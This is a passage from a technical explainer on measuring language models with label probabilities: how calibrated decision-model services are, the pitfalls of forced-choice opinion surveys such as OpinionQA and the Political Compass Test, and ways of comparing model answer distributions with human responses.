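In *System1-Arena*, the service also returned a distribution over the options or levels for the last two types. The developer doesn't need a chat template, a prefill or an extraction pattern, because the company converts the model's output into a label. Both companies charge only for input, at 10 cents per million tokens for OpenAI and 4.2 cents for Jev.

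The probabilities are central to the products. One customer, the document company Box, uses them to send lower-confidence cases to human reviewers. In a test on only 30 insurance certificates, Box reported the same accuracy as with OpenAI's ordinary text interface and about five times the speed.

*Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the launch announcement by Jev's founder (Almeida, 2026), describes the model's answers as calibrated and explains this to mean that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. That is weaker than calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy. A model that was right on 60% of its answers at 0.9 confidence and 40% at 0.6 would fit Almeida's description, but a company that trusted the 0.9 would let through four times as many errors as it expected. Choosing from a fixed list prevents invented labels but not wrong ones, and Jev missed 27.4% of the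 judgements in *System1-Arena*, so Almeida's claim that Jev can't hallucinate is true only of invented labels.

Neither company's short description explains how it produces its numbers. Almeida names a new architecture, a parallel sampler and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but these names don't show what the training rewarded or which tasks the company used to check the result. OpenAI says it built its service with GPT-6 Luna. That service could use a restricted softmax over label tokens, an extra output layer, or scores that the company rescales afterwards.

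In Willison's example, the service received a photograph of two pelicans and was asked whether it showed any mammals. It returned the question type, a name and a probability of 0.0, which aren't enough to calculate the label mass.

Users can still test the probabilities from the outside. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) tested six decision models, including Jev and OpenAI's. People had already labelled 100 conversations with an apartment leasing agent, and each model estimated the probability that a conversation contained an error, such as a failed booking.

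By default, these services flag an item when its probability is at least 0.50. In an example from Husain and Saha, a model gives every faulty conversation a probability of 0.40 and every sound one 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the default flags none of the faulty ones.

They then looked for thresholds at which a model caught at least 80% of the errors and at least 80% of the conversations it flagged had errors. Such thresholds existed for OpenAI's service, Perplexity's Decider and Liquid's d1-ultra, but not for Jev and the other two models. OpenAI's service separated the faulty conversations from the sound ones best. In *System1-Arena*, however, Jev was more accurate than OpenAI's service and had a lower Brier score. A hundred conversations from one company are a small sample, but the reversal is a good reason to compare services on the evaluator's own task.

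A threshold chosen and tested on the same items will look better than it is. Husain and Saha recommend dividing the labelled items into five parts, choosing the threshold on four of them and testing it on the fifth, then repeating this until each part has been used for testing. This uses the saved probabilities, so it requires no further calls to the service. If the company later changes the model behind the service, the old threshold may no longer fit, so the evaluator has to run the labelled items through the new model.

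## Questions with no correct answer: opinions and values

Opinion questions have no correct labels against which an evaluator can check a threshold or a readout. If a next-token readout scores 30% on a science test and the model's written answers score 60%, the readout is clearly faulty, but when the same readout indicates that the model opposes gun control, the result can look like a finding. Declining to answer is also a reasonable reply to an opinion question, and a method that always returns a letter can't record it.

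### Three things an evaluator may want to know

Suppose that a survey asks whether chatbots are too cautious, with the options "yes" and "no". An evaluator could be after any of these:

- the model's most likely reply;
- the model's distribution over replies, meaning how often it would say yes, say no or decline if many users asked;
- the model's estimate of how a population would answer.

A model that always answers yes may still correctly estimate that 55% of adults would say yes, so a good result on one target doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

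The most likely reply and the full distribution can also support opposite conclusions. In this invented example, an evaluator asks which of two models better represents the adults in a survey:

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Adults surveyed | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Model X | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Model Y | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Model X's top answer matches the majority's and model Y's doesn't. To compare the full distributions $p$ and $q$, the evaluator can use the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

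$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k - q_k|$$

The distance from the adults is 0.44 for X and 0.07 for Y. By this measure Y represents them far better.

### How OpinionQA reads an opinion

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 Pew polls. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups. For each question, they took the next-token probabilities of the option letters, excluded the refusal option and rescaled the other probabilities to sum to one.

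Most of the options form a scale, such as "A great deal" to "Not at all". The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance (WD), which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with $N$ options, the alignment between a model's distribution $D_m$ and a group's distribution $D_g$ is:

$$A = 1 - \frac{\text{WD}(D_m, D_g)}{N - 1}$$

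If everyone in a group chose the first of four options, a model that put all its probability on the second would score 0.67, and one that put it all on the fourth would score 0. The total variation distance from the group would be the same for both models.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model tuned on human feedback, typically gave a single option a probability above 0.99. Its top answers looked highly representative of Democrats, but its alignment with liberals across the whole distribution was only 0.721, lower than the 0.798 of ada, a small base model. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that text-davinci-003 reduces a group's range of opinions to the most common one.

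The letter probabilities also implied very few refusals, with rates as low as 1–2% for some models. This is weak evidence that the models would answer in writing, because Llama 2 7B often refused OpinionQA questions in Wang and colleagues' study.

### Alignment with whoever is most evenly divided

The high score of a small base model such as ada needs an explanation. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. People's answers split almost evenly on the question about sex but very unevenly on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year. The base models' probabilities were about equally spread out on both questions.

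All the models favored the letter A. When the researchers averaged over option orders to remove such preferences, the base models' answers became almost uniform, regardless of the question or model size. A model that always picks A would also produce this result. On a yes/no question, for example, it would answer "yes" in one order and "no" in the other. A near-even average can therefore mean that the model ignored the content, so it doesn't prove that the model has balanced views.

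Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 matched the census best, but it was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model has no sex or health insurance, so we can learn little about opinions from these questions alone. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the Pew questions and in two international surveys, where models seemed most aligned with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. In OpinionQA, base models had best matched moderates and people with low incomes, whose answers are the most even in their categories. All models had poorly matched widowed people and those over 65, whose answers are the least even in theirs. The high scores of base models may therefore reflect how evenly a group's answers are spread more than any opinions the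 models hold.

The same problem appears with a 2025 model and a different way of getting answers. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct state percentages for each option in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely the model's percentages matched the survey responses there. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text, because opinion there is close to evenly divided. Evaluators can catch this by also scoring an even split across the options. A model should beat that score before anyone interprets its alignment.

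### What models write when nobody makes them choose

The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of those studies used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

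The researchers kept the options in the prompt but no longer told the models to choose one. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 then gave a valid answer to 75.8% of the propositions, Llama 2 13B to 45.2% and Llama 2 7B to 6.5%. One version of GPT-3.5 gave one valid answer, while the other version and both versions of GPT-4 gave none.

Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. But 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only six refused to answer. An evaluator who counted all 100 as refusals would miss the 22 that argued for one side.

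Strengthening the demand with "or I will lose my job" kept Mistral v0.1 at 100% valid answers, made the Llama 2 models stop answering, and hardly affected GPT-4. Across ten paraphrases of the question, such as asking for the model's "view" or its "thoughts", GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 14.

In the last experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral wrote free text, such as a blog post, and the prompt still told them to take a clear stance. GPT-4 sorted the texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and its labels matched people's on at least 99% of a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition.

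Röttger and colleagues report that most changes moved the models to the right on economic questions and towards libertarian positions on social ones. The reversals all went from agreement to disagreement, so their political direction depends on how the propositions are worded. Disagreeing with an authoritarian statement, for instance, counts as libertarian. A general tendency to agree when the options are listed (acquiescence bias) could produce the same shift without any change in political views. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which measures political bias, collects open text alongside multiple-choice answers partly for this reason.

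Free-text answers may have the opposite tendency, since people labelled 158 of the 200 sampled texts as disagreeing. Free-text answers were more stable across paraphrases, but GPT-3.5's answers still contradicted each other on 13 propositions and Mistral's on 10.

### For and against forced choice

Some researchers defend forced choice because it makes results comparable. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed options lose much of the nuance in political views, but uses the Political Compass Test because it allows consistent comparison at scale, and cites earlier evidence that models lean in the same direction on different tests. Santurkar and colleagues also favor surveys because experts word the questions and thousands of people have already chosen among the same options. Those answers provide a human reference that is not available for a model's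 blog posts.

Forced answers are also the relevant ones for products that don't let the model stay neutral, such as a moderation tool that must mark each post as acceptable or not.

The main objection to forcing a model to pick a side is that its choice is poor evidence of what users will read. Röttger and colleagues see no justification for drawing conclusions from a forced choice if the model would normally present both sides. They recommend tests that resemble a particular use, with claims limited to that use. Direct questions may also miss values that appear in longer interactions. In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), eight models took part in role-play scenarios that evolved over several turns. Out of ten value dimensions, the models strongly expressed about 0.75 more on average at the peak stages than when answering direct political questions.

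Forced answers would be more convincing if they predicted other behaviour. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared letter probabilities, full-answer scoring and sampled written answers on 206 questions from the World Values Survey. It also had the models rate related actions, such as taking elderly parents into the home or finding them a care facility. Correlations between the stated values and the action ratings were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Written answers gave the highest correlations for only some models, reaching about 0.4 for two Qwen models.

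Full-answer scoring changed least when Shen and colleagues altered the prompt or the options. They point out that stability alone proves little, because a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable. When a written answer contains no valid option, they count it as an equal fraction of a vote for every option, which makes refusals look like divided opinion.

The two positions conflict mainly over what forced-choice results can support. These results can show that one model picks more left-wing options than another under a given prompt, but not that the first model expresses left-wing views when users ask open questions.

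### One reply, many replies or stated percentages

Many survey studies can't estimate a distribution of answers because they collect only one reply per question. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists how 25 studies obtained their answers. Ten used a single reply per question, three with greedy decoding and seven by sampling once. Five read the probabilities, and eight collected between 5 and 100 samples.

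A few samples can easily miss a minority answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 lowers the chance of "no" to about 4%, so five replies will all be "yes" about 81% of the time.

Libovický tested the effect with 143 questions from the World Values Survey and four small tuned models, measuring the squared difference between average answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, its difference from US respondents was 0.188 with greedy decoding and 0.022 with sampling. Between countries, the difference ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. Changing only the decoding method therefore moved the model's difference from US respondents from the range seen between Western countries to well above that seen between any two countries.

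A model's average answers can be close to people's even when its combinations of answers are unnatural. People who hold one view tend to hold certain others, and Libovický measured whether the model's answers were correlated in the same way across sampled conversations. The distance between Mistral's pattern of correlations and the US pattern was 1.62, while the distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

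If the target is a population's distribution, the evaluator can simply ask the model for it. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared letter probabilities with two written formats. In one, the model wrote 30 letters as if drawing answers from the group. In the other, it stated a percentage for each option. These are the average total variation distances from the human answers, over three datasets:

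| Model | Letter probabilities | 30 letters | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

An even split over the options would have scored a distance of 0.363, better than the letter probabilities of all three models. GPT-4's distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273 after temperature scaling, so much of its error was overconfidence. The same correction lowered Llama's only to 0.469.

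A simpler test shows why letter probabilities fail here. Meister and colleagues told a model how likely a biased coin was to land on heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" did not match the stated odds, although it could report those odds correctly in writing.

A method that estimates a population's answers better can describe the model itself less well. Liu and colleagues had three models simulate a country's respondents on World Values Survey questions, and found that the stated percentages and the letter probabilities had different top answers on 37% of the questions. The stated percentages aligned better with the human distributions, scoring 0.843 to 0.875 compared with 0.765 to 0.804 for the letter probabilities. The two methods' top answers were about equally close to the population's most common answer, so the stated percentages scored better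 because of how they were spread across the options.

One proposed method takes a weighted average of the letter probabilities and the stated percentages. Over six models and three datasets, its top answer matched that of the letter probabilities on 95.6% of questions, up from 71.6% for the stated percentages alone, but its distance from the human answers rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. The method assumes that the letter probabilities reflect the answers the model would write, which is true only if the model's reply starts with a letter. The average also mixes two targets, so reporting both distributions separately would be more informative.

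### Eight ways to simulate a respondent

Some researchers simulate individual people instead of whole groups. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a real survey respondent and had them predict that person's answer. They collected 32 million answers from ten open models in the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three of the four surveys covered votes in the 2016 US election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, and the fourth covered social change in the United States.

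The table gives results for the German election of 2025, which took place too late for most of the models to have seen its results in training. The first two columns show the estimated change from plain first-token probabilities. F1 measures how well a method predicts individuals, and distance is the total variation from the real answers of groups such as women or people in one state. The last column covers all four surveys and shows how well the answers of the largest models agreed when the options changed order or format, with 1 as perfect agreement:

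| Method | F1 | Distance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | – | – | 0.27 |
| The same, with other tokens blocked | +0.066 | −0.069 | 0.53 |
| Probabilities after "My answer is" | +0.059 | −0.202 | 0.32 |
| One option in enforced JSON | +0.218 | −0.287 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning, then an option, in JSON | +0.196 | −0.312 | 0.69 |
| Stated percentages in JSON | +0.216 | −0.296 | 0.60 |
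| Free reply, then classified | +0.184 | −0.306 | 0.76 |
| Free reply, then turned into percentages | +0.177 | −0.319 | 0.69 |

Having the model choose one option in JSON predicted individuals' answers best on all three election surveys. Percentages stated by the model came closest to the groups' answers on every survey except this one, though their advantage over first-token probabilities was not statistically significant for the US election. Reasoning did not consistently help.

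Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate respondents. Their results support this for the methods as they implemented them, but the use of probabilities may not be what caused the worse results. When a model must answer in JSON, greedy decoding also picks the most probable permitted token, but later in the reply. The difference may instead come from where in the reply the choice is read, the answer format, or how tokens are matched to options. Token-based methods also produced more invalid answers, which counted as errors in F1, and larger models sometimes did about as well with these methods as with the others.

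In a simulation based on the World Values Survey, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* found that first-token probabilities closely tracked the answers from repeated generation and took much less computation. This result is compatible with the advice against using first-token probabilities, because a model's probabilities can closely match its own written answers even when both are far from what people say.

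Written answers still have to be matched to the options. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, tested only this step and did not compare the answers with human survey data. Their simple rule scores each option by the share of its words that appear in the reply, and returns no label if nothing matches or two options tie. On replies to a psychological questionnaire and two knowledge tests, its labels matched human labels more often than those from four classifiers based on RoBERTa, a small encoder.

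The classifiers were trained mostly on artificial replies made from templates, so training on real replies might have reversed the result, as Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned extractor suggests. On the knowledge tests, three of the four classifiers never recognised when a reply contained no valid answer. In an opinion survey, this error would record refusals as opinions.

### Labels on which people disagree

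Text classification can also lack a single correct answer. Suppose 100 people label the airport reply, and 60 choose B (partly complies) and 40 choose C (refuses). A model's probability for B could estimate the chance that B is the majority's label, which could be near 100%, or the share of people who would choose B, which is 60%. One probability can't express both, so good calibration against majority labels doesn't show that a model can predict how much people disagree.

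Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, compared two ways of estimating such disagreement. Most of their items ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each has about 100 human labels. One method renormalises the next-token probabilities of the numbered options. The other samples many replies and counts the labels. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance from the human labels, which is 0 for identical distributions:

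| Model | Probabilities, numbers | Samples, numbers | Samples, label names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL (11B) | 0.258 | 0.263 | 0.232 |
| OPT-IML-Max (30B) | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.233 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.315 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.330 | 0.334 | 0.344 |
| Stable Vicuna (13B) | 0.328 | 0.504 | 0.502 |

With numbered options, the two methods differed by less than 0.02 for eight of the nine models tested, as one would expect if the models replied with a number straight away. The exception was Stable Vicuna, which did much worse with sampling. Having the models write label names made more difference, but it helped some models and hurt others.

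These estimates come from only 100 items in each of three datasets. In the full comparison, a 355-million-parameter RoBERTa model fine-tuned for the task came at least as close to the human labels as any of the large models did on two of these datasets.
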